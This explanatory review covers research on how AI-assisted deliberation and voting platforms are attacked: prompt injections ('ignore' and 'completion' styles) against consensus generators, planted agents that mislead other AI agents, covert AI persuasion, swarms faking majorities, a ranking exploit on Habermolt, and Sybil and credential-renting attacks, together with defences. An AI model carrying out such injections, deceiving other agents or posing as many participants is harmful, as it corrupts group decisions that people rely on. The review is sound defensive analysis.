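Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, measured how often injected instructions work. They used opinions that 1,034 people had written for the Habermas Machine study, in groups of three to six, and kept only questions of the form "Should…?". In each test, they replaced one person's opinion with an attack and asked a language model for a consensus statement. A small classifier labelled the statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. An attack counted as successful if the label differed from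 that of the statement the model wrote without the attack.

The researchers wrote 40 attack texts in five styles: emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements, invented statistics, direct orders, and claims that no agreement was possible. Each could argue for or against the proposal. "Ignore" attacks told the model to abandon its task. "Completion" attacks first supplied a fake finished answer, so the model would treat its task as done and start on a new one.

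Attack success rates on LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranged from 26% for ignore attacks that supported the proposal to 46% for completion attacks that criticised it. Rates on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano ranged from 25% to 34%. Ambiguous statements were the easiest to change. Completion attacks against the proposal turned 96% of LLaMA's ambiguous statements into disagreement, compared with 64% of those that had agreed. Closely divided groups, which most need a trustworthy mediator, are therefore the most vulnerable to these attacks.

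Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals or false statistics. This suggests that the main problem is that the model fails to separate participants' text from its own instructions, since a model that was just easy to persuade should have responded to the statistics too. Some attacks backfired, and 76% of LLaMA's ambiguous statements moved towards agreement when "ignore" attacks criticised the proposal.

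Larger groups gave little protection. Gudiño and colleagues repeated the tests with statements by candidates in Swiss parliamentary elections, combining 5 to 40 opinions at a time. A single attack changed the result in 20% to 26% of cases. Attacks worked even in groups of more than 30, where one honest vote would have counted for about 3% of the total.

These rates apply to a single draft by one model. The complete Habermas Machine writes 16 drafts and then has people vote on them, so a sound draft might still win. It is unclear how much this helps, because every draft is based on the same hostile text and all 16 may well fail.

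A change of stance is also a rough measure of manipulation. Even without an attack, 56% of the Habermas Machine's statements and 63% of LLaMA's didn't match the side the group leaned towards. This isn't necessarily a fault, because common ground can differ from the majority's position. The researchers left such cases out of the tests.

### Better defences, and what they fixed

Gudiño and colleagues first tried a defence called direct preference optimization. They showed the model pairs of its own statements, one written normally and one written under attack, and trained it to favour the normal one. For completion attacks against the proposal, LLaMA's failure rate fell from 46% to 19%, but 46% of its ambiguous statements still turned into disagreement. GPT-4.1 Nano hardly improved.

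Gudiño-Rosero's October 2026 thesis extends the tests to seven models and 35,521 pairs of statements. Ambiguous statements were again the most vulnerable in every model. Attacks in favour of a proposal did better than attacks against it, the reverse of the earlier result, so neither direction seems inherently easier. In nearly all the models, attacks whose aims matched the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those that matched left-wing pro-independence parties, so the same technique may help some political causes more than others.

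The newer defence has three layers. First, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a reasoning model that checks text against a written policy, screens each opinion and deletes suspected attacks. Next, other models reduce each remaining opinion to a stance and a short list of reasons, which removes most of the attacker's wording. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the drafting model to list everyone's stance, identify the majority and then write a statement that follows it. The table shows the effect on LLaMA 3.1 8B.

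| Defence | Statements whose stance changed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to follow the majority | 20.2% |

The starting figure is higher than any in the 2025 tests of the same model, but the two studies used different questions and scoring, so the difference doesn't mean that attacks had become more effective.

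The second row is puzzling, because the detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged none of the genuine opinions. If hardly any attacks reached the drafting model, most of the remaining 47.7% can't come from following injected instructions. More likely, the model is bad at counting opinions and changes its answer when one disappears. That would explain why training it to count helped most. Giving a model a calculator to count with, and no extra training, cut failures to 29.6%.

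However, the training rewards statements that take the majority's side, which is easy to check but isn't the same as finding common ground. Even without an attack, the full defence changed the stance of about 15% of statements. Platform operators who only want to know which side has more support could count votes instead of using a language model.

The detector may also become less effective over time, because, as Gudiño-Rosero warns, attackers can study any published detector and write texts that get past it. The tests covered only attacks in ordinary readable language. Stricter rules would also flag honest participants. The detector's written policy already forbids participants to mention AI, which an honest person might do when answering one of the questions in the data, about whether to restrict the use of algorithms in hiring.

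All seven models are small. Gudiño-Rosero reports results for the full defence on only one of them, LLaMA 3.1 8B, which was released in July 2024. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, but they are more relevant to a council or charity that runs a small free model on its own computers.

### AI delegates

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write, read and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents do all three for their users. An agent first interviews its user and records what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. It then looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user sets and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. In each one, it writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The platform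 uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews them about that topic before it takes part.

By May 2026, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions. To look for signs of misrepresentation, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same content. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745 on average, and those written after a topic interview scored 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same words. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747.

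Those results suggest that agents partly fill gaps in their knowledge with a language model's usual answer. If so, a deliberation among 50 delegates may contain far fewer than 50 independent views. The evidence is indirect, however. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may already hold more distinctive views. A better test would compare opinions that users write themselves with those their agents write for them.

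Users can read and correct anything their agent submits, but of 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted opinions, only eight had ever revised one. Each week, another language model compares the agent's unreviewed actions with its memory, and the platform emails the user the action that looks most likely to misrepresent them. This could catch an agent that departs from its memory, but it is less likely to catch one whose memory is wrong. Correcting the memory doesn't change the opinions the agent has already submitted in other deliberations.

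None of this would reveal a principal who tells an agent to misreport. Users can also connect agents that they run themselves, and the platform can't directly see those agents' instructions. In the Habermas Machine, the model that predicts a member's ranking reads that member's opinion and the machine's own drafts, but on Habermolt, agents rank statements written by other people's agents, so an instruction injected into one statement could reach many voting agents at once.

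The voting procedure also has a weakness. When someone proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every absent agent's ranking until that agent next checks in. Suppose ten agents rank statements A and B above C and D, and ten others do the opposite. While they are all absent, an operator with a 21st account adds statement E and ranks it first. The 20 absent agents split ten to ten between E and each of the other statements, so the operator's vote makes E the winner before any other agent has read it. This follows from the published rule, but Low and colleagues don't report that anyone has exploited it. The platform could prevent it by requiring a minimum share of agents to rank a statement themselves before it can win.

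### Human votes and traceable contributions

A vote by the members on the final text remains the most direct check, because they can reject a statement no matter how an attacker influenced it. The vote works best if the ballot includes "none of these", since an attack may have biased every option. It also requires real voters who have read the text, but fake accounts can vote too, and a fake majority in the earlier discussion may sway honest members.

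Members could also check the earlier steps. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the rankings the model predicted for them, so they can correct mistakes. A platform could also link each claim in the statement to the opinions behind it. Readers would then see whether a sentence drew on 12 people or on one. A sentence that came from an injected instruction would have no honest opinions to support it. A language model could invent those links, so someone would have to check a sample of them.

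Participants can check a statement more easily in small groups. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents divided into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine writes a statement for each table, combines these statements in groups of ten, then combines the ten results into one. A hostile text directly affects only one table, where nine other people can compare the statement with what they wrote. If the text still influences that table's statement, the statement is one of ten combined at the next stage. Random seating would make it harder for an operator to fill a table with false accounts, though someone who controlled a tenth of all accounts would still have an average of one at each table.

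The organiser must also decide how much authority to give the statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for public decisions about AI in which the result of a deliberation can be advice, a decision that takes effect unless someone vetoes it, or a binding decision. Ovadya and colleagues warn against making results binding when the process can't withstand hostile participants, and want outsiders to be able to follow how the process reached its result. The published injection tests don't cover a complete system with people voting at the end, so for now there is a good case for treating these statements as advice.

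## AI participants that persuade the others

A hostile account can also change a result by persuading honest participants, without submitting any false forecasts itself. Suppose 100 honest forecasters give probabilities spread evenly from 0.20 to 0.40, and a misleading comment persuades each of them to raise their forecast by five percentage points. The mean, median and trimmed mean all rise from 0.30 to 0.35. In the earlier example, ten false accounts in 100 moved the median by only about one percentage point. Here all 100 forecasts are sincere and come from real people, so no aggregator can filter them out and no check of the forecasters' identities will reveal a problem.

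Under scoring rules, forecasters misled by a comment lose points, but the account that posted it loses none if its own forecast was honest. If the platform scores people relative to one another, that account gains from their losses. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter also doesn't penalize an account for comments that mislead others.

Deliberation platforms exist partly so that people can change one another's minds, so persuasion isn't wrong in itself. It becomes manipulation when the arguments are deceptive, or when one operator poses as many people who agree. Limiting the number of accounts an operator can have can prevent only the posing, because a deceptive argument needs just one account.

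### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence on persuasion by argument comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). In three experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

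| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | – | about 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the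 charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. People changed their views more in conversations with more claims, whether or not the claims were accurate, and were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

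Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested more directly whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could move belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, but an attacker can use a different model. A later correction reversed the effect, but this helps a platform only if somebody notices the falsehood before the vote.

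These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Fading matters a great deal in a long election campaign but much less on a platform where people vote an hour after reading the comments, because the attacker needs the effect to last only until the vote.

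### Why the setting matters

People in these experiments had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour on a conversation that someone else had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up.
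- The second used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

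That conclusion is less reassuring for a deliberation platform. The most likely reason for the gap is that someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with emails gives it few chances to bring up economic policy. People who join a consultation on a car ban come to read arguments about it, so they are closer to the third group than to the first, and an attacker doesn't have to work to get their attention.

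The effect on a platform would probably still be smaller than 21 points, because users see many people's arguments, including replies to the attacker's, and most read comments without joining a long exchange. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that an AI conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message. Those figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points, far more than most of the false-report attacks on a median could achieve with the same number of accounts.

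### Faking a majority

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a second way AI participants could persuade others. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adjust to people's reactions and need little supervision. Such accounts could introduce the same idea in many communities and endorse one another's posts. People would then mistake one operator's opinion for a broad consensus, and people tend to adopt what their peers seem to believe. The crowd's judgement would also get worse as people's errors became less independent.

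Schroeder and colleagues document some tactics that could help fake a consensus. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them. Schroeder and colleagues only predict the faked consensus itself. They call its routes to harm "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms and governments respond, and they don't identify a swarm that has changed a group's decision.

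The best sceptical reply is that attention is scarcer than persuasive text. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional methods, but not drastically so. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had such a powerful tool, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Schroeder and colleagues themselves note that in Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute some of this to the limits of human operators, which AI could remove, but writing posts faster wouldn't by itself make more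 people read them.

This reply is convincing for national elections. It is weaker for a Polis conversation with a few hundred participants, where the software shows participants each statement and twenty accounts would be a noticeable share of the group. Successful covert persuasion would also be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only modest evidence that it isn't happening.

Experiments with people suggest that apparent agreement among AI agents has some effect on opinions. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. When the agents adopted the opposing view one after another, people's confidence rose later, but the increase lasted.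 The effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value, which make up most of what people discuss on deliberation platforms. Some people resisted because the agents sounded scripted, and held their original views more firmly.

A unanimous group also makes more opposing arguments than a lone dissenter, so this experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of how many participants disagreed from the effect of what they said. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because hiding the vote count won't stop twenty accounts from posting twenty arguments.

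AI accounts can pull a group towards their own view without planning to. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents repeatedly paired up over 40 rounds and tried to settle on a common description of an abstract shape. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they mostly adapted to the humans. When they made up a third, they supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions, and when they made up three-quarters, the group settled on their way of seeing the shape. The agents started out close together because they ran on the same model, and they then changed less than the people did. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but gradually accepted it. Few people have strong views about how to describe a shape, so real disputes may go differently. Still, honest agents running on the same model might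 act as a bloc in a discussion as well as in an averaged forecast.

### Planted agents in groups of AI agents

More participants may soon be AI delegates like those on Habermolt, or forecasting bots that read other users' comments. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how easily AI agents mislead one another. In each run, ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and none, one or three of them kept asserting the same plausible wrong answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each honest agent for its answer. They used six models, most small or inexpensive, and didn't warn the honest agents or ask them to check claims.

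| Planted agents | Honest agents that ended with the wrong answer | Average total giving the wrong answer, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 44.8% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 60.5% | 7.2 |

The last column includes both the planted agents and the honest agents they misled. On average, a single planted agent misled enough others to reach the median's breakdown point.

Being in a group did little to protect the honest agents. A lone honest agent facing one planted agent adopted the wrong answer 46% of the time, compared with 39% for honest agents in the group of ten on the same questions, and the difference could be due to chance. Honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer helped to convert the rest. The chance that an honest agent would switch in a given round rose from 9% if no other honest agent had switched to 66% if at least five had. About 80% of the damage occurred in the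 first four rounds.

A moderator who read the discussion would have missed most of this persuasion. With three planted agents, honest agents privately gave the wrong answer after 52% of their turns but openly endorsed it in only 20%. Knowing more didn't reliably protect agents from persuasion. Two models knew 85% of the answers in one set of questions beforehand, but one abandoned a quarter of those correct answers and the other abandoned four-fifths.

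*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker meant only to prevent agreement. Agents running on GPT-4o each stood at a position from 0 to 20 on a line and had ten rounds to gather at one point. Groups without an insider succeeded 95% of the time. The rate fell to 86% with an insider that was simply instructed to disrupt the group, and to 83% with one that had been trained on a model of the group. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so the difference between the two insiders could be chance. Results also varied with the honest agents' assigned personalities, and in one mix the groups agreed more often with the trained insider than without it.

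These results may not transfer to people. All the agents in a run of Huang and colleagues' experiment used the same model, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the others, while a human group has more varied knowledge and experience. The agents remembered only the last five rounds and had no reputation or money at stake. Huang and colleagues also note that people facing a majority usually go along in public while privately keeping their own view, the reverse of what these agents did. Sun and colleagues' task had no facts or values to argue about. The findings apply most directly to groups of AI agents, though the strongest current models might resist influence better.

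### Protecting independent judgement

The most useful safeguard is to collect everyone's forecast or vote before they see the discussion. Comments on the platform can't influence that first result, and publishing it beside the final one shows how much the discussion changed people's answers, though not whether they had good reasons to change them. Using only the first result would lose what participants learn from one another. First answers also aren't fully independent if participants have all consulted the same chatbot, and false accounts can still vote in the first round.

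A platform could estimate the effect of the comments more directly by hiding them from a random tenth of participants until the end. The Polis conversations that Gelauff studied had a median size of 332, so a tenth would be about 33 people. At that size, if opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of less than about nine points would be hard to tell from chance. The method therefore suits large consultations better than small ones.

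Platforms can easily hide running totals until people have answered, which removes the simplest sign of a majority. Lee and Lee suggest delaying signs of agreement in this way, though they didn't test it. Hiding totals doesn't make an argument less persuasive, and readers can still count the comments on each side. Prediction markets can't use this method because traders need to see the price.

Labelling AI participants may not make them less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which most people believed the labels but were just as persuaded by the messages. A label could even make an AI more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds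 more, because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also reports that people were more open to opposing views when they believed an AI had written them.

Labels would work better against a fake majority if they showed which accounts share an operator or a model, so that readers could count twenty such accounts that agree as one opinion. Dishonest operators won't volunteer that information, so the platform would have to find it itself.

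Limiting how much each participant can post, and how often others see it, addresses the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues identified. Their length and speed limits cut the AI's effect by about four points, but it was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater. The limits should apply from the start, since the planted agents did most of their damage early. Showing each reader a random selection of comments, instead of the most popular ones, would also stop accounts from promoting one another's posts. Both measures would sometimes keep a real expert's explanation from people who need it, and an operator can get around per-account limits by opening more accounts.

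## Proving who is a person, limiting accounts and sampling participants

Most of the defences described so far, from medians to posting limits, work only if one operator can't open as many accounts as it likes. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the attack its name, showed how hard that is to ensure.

### Without a trusted authority

Douceur considered networks where messages are the only information computers have about one another. Suppose one computer has to check that ten unknown senders are ten separate machines. If no trusted party can vouch for them, it can only set all ten a task that one machine couldn't complete alone, such as ten hard calculations with a short deadline.

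Testing machines' computing power limits false identities but doesn't prevent them. A machine with 1,000 times the power of the weakest one the network admits can pass as 1,000 machines. All identities must also be tested at the same time, because otherwise one machine can pass the tests for many identities in turn. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets five false identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

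To stop one participant from posing as many, a network without a central authority needs members with nearly equal resources, simultaneous checks across the whole system, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are dishonest members. Douceur thought large networks could not meet these conditions in practice.

Tests of human effort, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, rely on a few seconds of human attention being hard to supply in bulk. AI systems can solve these puzzles, so an operator with more computing power can pass as more people.

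Many platforms implicitly rely on an authority. A site that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies to keep numbers scarce, which isn't their job. Douceur warned that such a system can fail when the authority changes its practices for unrelated reasons, and cheap virtual numbers have caused roughly that kind of failure. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack, but adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that the authority issues each participant only one identity.

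### Voting rules that ignore extra accounts

A voting rule under which extra accounts never help might let a platform avoid identity checks, but the outcome may then depend largely on chance. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every rule that treats all options alike and never rewards a voter for casting extra votes or not voting. Such a rule sometimes picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one every voter prefers, or flips a coin if even one voter disagrees. With only two options, a coin flip would therefore decide a vote that split 100 to 1.

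The result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each one cost a fraction c of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have at least one vote, the best rule then gives the leading option a chance of winning of

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. One more vote raises the chance by at most c, which is also what it costs, so nobody gains by adding it. With c = 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance and a lead of four makes victory certain. In a large electorate very close results are rare, so the rule nearly always picks the majority's choice.

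The rule is weak because c can be very small. If an account costs $3 and winning is worth $10,000 to somebody, c is 0.0003, and the result is certain only with a lead of about 1,670 votes. The rule also fails when supporters share the cost. In a 2–2 tie with c = 0.15, the two supporters of one option can each add a vote, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Each supporter spends 15% of what winning is worth to them and gains 30 percentage points in the chance of winning.

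Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands such coalitions, but it responds poorly to votes. In very large electorates, if c is 0.1 and each voter's chance of preferring the first option is between one-third and two-thirds, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time.

### Counting heads and counting money

A platform can make extra accounts useless by basing influence on money instead of on the number of accounts, as prediction markets do, but this gives rich participants more influence than poor ones.

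In quadratic voting, casting n votes costs n² dollars or credits, so people can express strong preferences, but each further vote costs more than the last. With $100, one account can buy 10 votes. If the same person splits the money between 100 accounts, each account can buy one vote for $1, for a total of 100 votes.

| Rule | Influence of $100 in one account | Influence of $100 split over 100 accounts |
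|---|---|---|
| Influence proportional to money | 100 | 100 |
| Quadratic voting | 10 | 100 |
| One account, one vote | 1 | 100 |

Splitting a budget over m accounts multiplies a quadratic voter's influence by √m. Charging for accounts reduces the gain. At $3 per extra account, the best plan for someone with $100 is to open 16 extra accounts and spend the remaining $52 on votes, which buys about 30 votes. With $10,000, the same approach buys about 2,900 votes, compared with 100 from a single account. Big spenders can therefore buy votes at a roughly constant price of $3.50 each, although quadratic voting is meant to restrain them. To remove the advantage, an extra account would have to cost half the voter's budget.

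The incentive to open many accounts is even stronger in quadratic funding, where a sponsor tops up donations to public projects. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A single donation of $100 yields $100, so the sponsor adds nothing, but the same $100 split into 100 donations of $1 yields $10,000 (100²), of which the sponsor pays $9,900. Sponsors scale these sums down to fit their budgets, but an operator who owns the project and all 100 accounts can still recover the donations and keep the top-up. Identity checks are therefore at least as necessary under quadratic rules as in an ordinary ballot.

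### Phone numbers, documents and deposits

Most platforms first ask for a phone number or email address. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reviewed these checks and found that none of the identifiers is scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people. Requiring one guarantees only that each account costs something, such as the $3 a month that Selvam and colleagues assumed for a prepaid number. The requirement also excludes people who share a phone or don't want to be traceable.

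Checking identity documents raises an attacker's costs, but it also reduces honest users' privacy. The platform typically asks for a photograph of the user holding a driving licence or passport. Adler and colleagues point out that AI tools can fake such pictures and that attackers can buy real ones. The platform also learns who the user is, although it only needs to know that the user is a person who hasn't registered before. People without documents can't take part, and dissidents may reasonably decide not to.

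Platforms can discourage false accounts by requiring a refundable deposit for every account. An attacker who gets the deposit back loses only the interest, which at 5% a year is about 21 cents on $50 held for a month. If the platform catches one false account in ten and keeps its deposit, the expected cost rises to about $5 per account. The deterrent effect therefore depends on detection, and a wealthy attacker may be willing to pay that much. Deposits also exclude people who can't spare $50, and honest users would lose money if the platform kept their deposits by mistake.

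### Personhood credentials

A proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to one distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues call their version a personhood credential. It works in four steps:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they are real and don't already have a credential from it. At least part of this check happens offline.
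2. The person stores the credential on their own device.
3. When they join a platform, the device proves that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The platform receives a pseudonym that is always the same for that credential on that platform, but different on every other platform.

If a person tries to open a second account, the platform receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. It can also use the pseudonym to keep out someone it has banned. The issuer can't trace what the person does, and different platforms can't link their accounts for the same person, even if they all share their records.

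The limit is one credential per person *per issuer*, so if a platform accepts five issuers, one person may be able to open five accounts. Accepting several issuers also gives people a choice and prevents one organisation from deciding who counts as a person, so a platform has to weigh these benefits against the looser limit.

The design relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or forge the cryptography. Requiring people to appear in person or show a physical document makes enrolment expensive and may exclude those who live far from an office or have no papers. The cryptographic protection lasts only until someone breaks the method in use, so issuers need a way to replace that method.

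Related systems already exist. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as particularly relevant, and the European Union's digital identity wallets as another project with similar aims. World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, issues credentials to people who let a device scan their irises. The scans make it harder for one person to enrol twice, but they put off people who don't want to give a company biometric data.

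The most serious weakness is that people can rent out their credentials. Someone with no interest in a local consultation might let an AI agent use theirs for a fee. The credential would pass every check, because it belongs to a real person who has only one.

Adler and colleagues require that credentials expire or that holders periodically prove again that they are real people. This works well against theft, but someone who willingly sold a credential will return for the next check. At an illustrative price of $20 each, the 18 accounts that formed a false group in the Polis example would cost $360. A platform could ask for a fingerprint or face scan at each vote. The operator would then have to coordinate 18 real people every time, but honest voters would have to be scanned too.

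The privacy protections make renting harder to notice, because an issuer can't see where people use its credentials and so can't tell that one buyer is using 500 of them. A dishonest issuer is a bigger problem. A government with a stake in the result could create credentials for people who don't exist, and a platform couldn't distinguish them from real ones.

Even an unrented credential shows only that a person holds the account, not that the person wrote what it submits.

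### Trust graphs, reputation tiers and detection

Some platforms could use members' relationships instead of documents to identify real people. An attacker can easily create 1,000 accounts and link them to one another, but persuading real members to link to them is harder. The false accounts then form a large cluster with only a few connections to everyone else, and the platform can limit how many accounts it accepts through those connections.

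This guarantee depends on how well members judge whom to trust. The method needs no documents, but the platform has to collect a map of who knows whom. The method also shuts out newcomers with no friends on the site. AI weakens the guarantee, because an agent can hold friendly conversations with thousands of people for months until some accept it as a contact.

Reputation tiers let anyone join but give new accounts little influence, as the influence limiter does. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes such a system for AI agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge. Newcomers have the minimum voting weight, can't review others' work and have their own contributions examined more closely. An agent's basic reputation is

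(good outcomes + 1) ÷ (all outcomes + 2),

so an agent with eight good outcomes and no bad ones scores 0.9.

Johnson tested the system in a simulation with 100 agents of seven types. Under moderately difficult conditions, its precision, the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance, was 0.826, compared with 0.791 for a simple majority vote. Under harder conditions, the figures were 0.807 and 0.740. Under good conditions, the system did slightly worse than a majority vote. Most of the benefit came from making agents commit to their votes before seeing others', which added more than eight percentage points. Reputation weighting added about three points under moderate conditions and seven under hard ones.

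The simulation didn't thoroughly test Sybil attacks, which Johnson leaves to later work. Each agent's identity is just an access key, so the system doesn't stop one operator from building 50 good reputations. Votes count as good outcomes if they match the final decision, so a group large enough to determine decisions would also improve its own scores, as with X's rater filter. Honest specialists who often disagree with the majority would lose influence.

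An operator can also fake a reputation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent that registers several identities and uses them to praise one another. Many independent parties then seem to trust the agent when another agent checks its record. Reid and colleagues found that no reputation system in use could both resist Sybil attacks and correct for language models' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism.

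Platforms can also search for groups of accounts that behave alike, as X and Polymarket do. This doesn't burden honest users unless the platform mistakes them for a coordinated group, but it isn't guaranteed to find every group that is coordinating. Reid and colleagues describe detection as a way to recover from an attack rather than prevent one, which seems right for a vote that closes before the analysis is finished.

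### Inviting a random sample

All these measures try to reduce the number of false accounts. A platform can instead make those accounts less useful by choosing at random who takes part in each decision. X already does something similar when it asks selected contributors to rate a note.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 registered accounts, of which 200, or 2%, are false. Honest people often ignore invitations, but an AI agent can accept every one. If f is the false share of the register and r is the proportion of honest people who respond, the expected false share of participants is approximately

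f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × r).

| Honest people who respond | False share of participants |
|---|---|
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

The formula also applies to an open consultation in which all 200 false accounts and a proportion r of the honest members take part. If 5% of honest members would join an open consultation and the same proportion would respond to a random invitation, inviting people at random gives no protection. It helps when the platform raises the response rate by reminding or paying people to take part, which it can afford to do for a few hundred people but not for 10,000.

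Drawing names from an electoral roll or a list of postal addresses gives much better protection. The attacker's accounts aren't on the list, so opening more of them doesn't help. This kind of recruitment is slow and expensive, and it excludes both people who aren't on the list and volunteers who may know the subject best. An invited person can also sell their place or let an AI system answer.

Small panels are also more likely to include a large share of false members by chance. If 10% of the entries on a register are false and everyone invited accepts, the chance that at least a third of the panel is false is about 1.3% for a panel of ten (four or more members) and about four in a million for a panel of 50.

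### Protecting the status quo

Even after false accounts get in, a platform can choose a voting rule that limits what they can change. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, avoid Conitzer's negative result by favouring the status quo instead of treating all options equally. They argue that keeping things as they are is usually less dangerous than letting false accounts change them.

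Let σ be the false share of all votes. Under their rule, a proposal passes only if it receives more than

1/2 + σ/2

of the votes. Even if every false account supports the proposal, the false accounts contribute σ, so more than (1 − σ)/2 must come from genuine voters. That is a majority of genuine voters, who make up 1 − σ of the total.

The disadvantage appears when the false accounts oppose a change that most people want. Genuine voters then have to reach the higher threshold alone.

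| False share of votes | Share of all votes needed for change | Share of genuine voters needed if all false accounts oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61% |
| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
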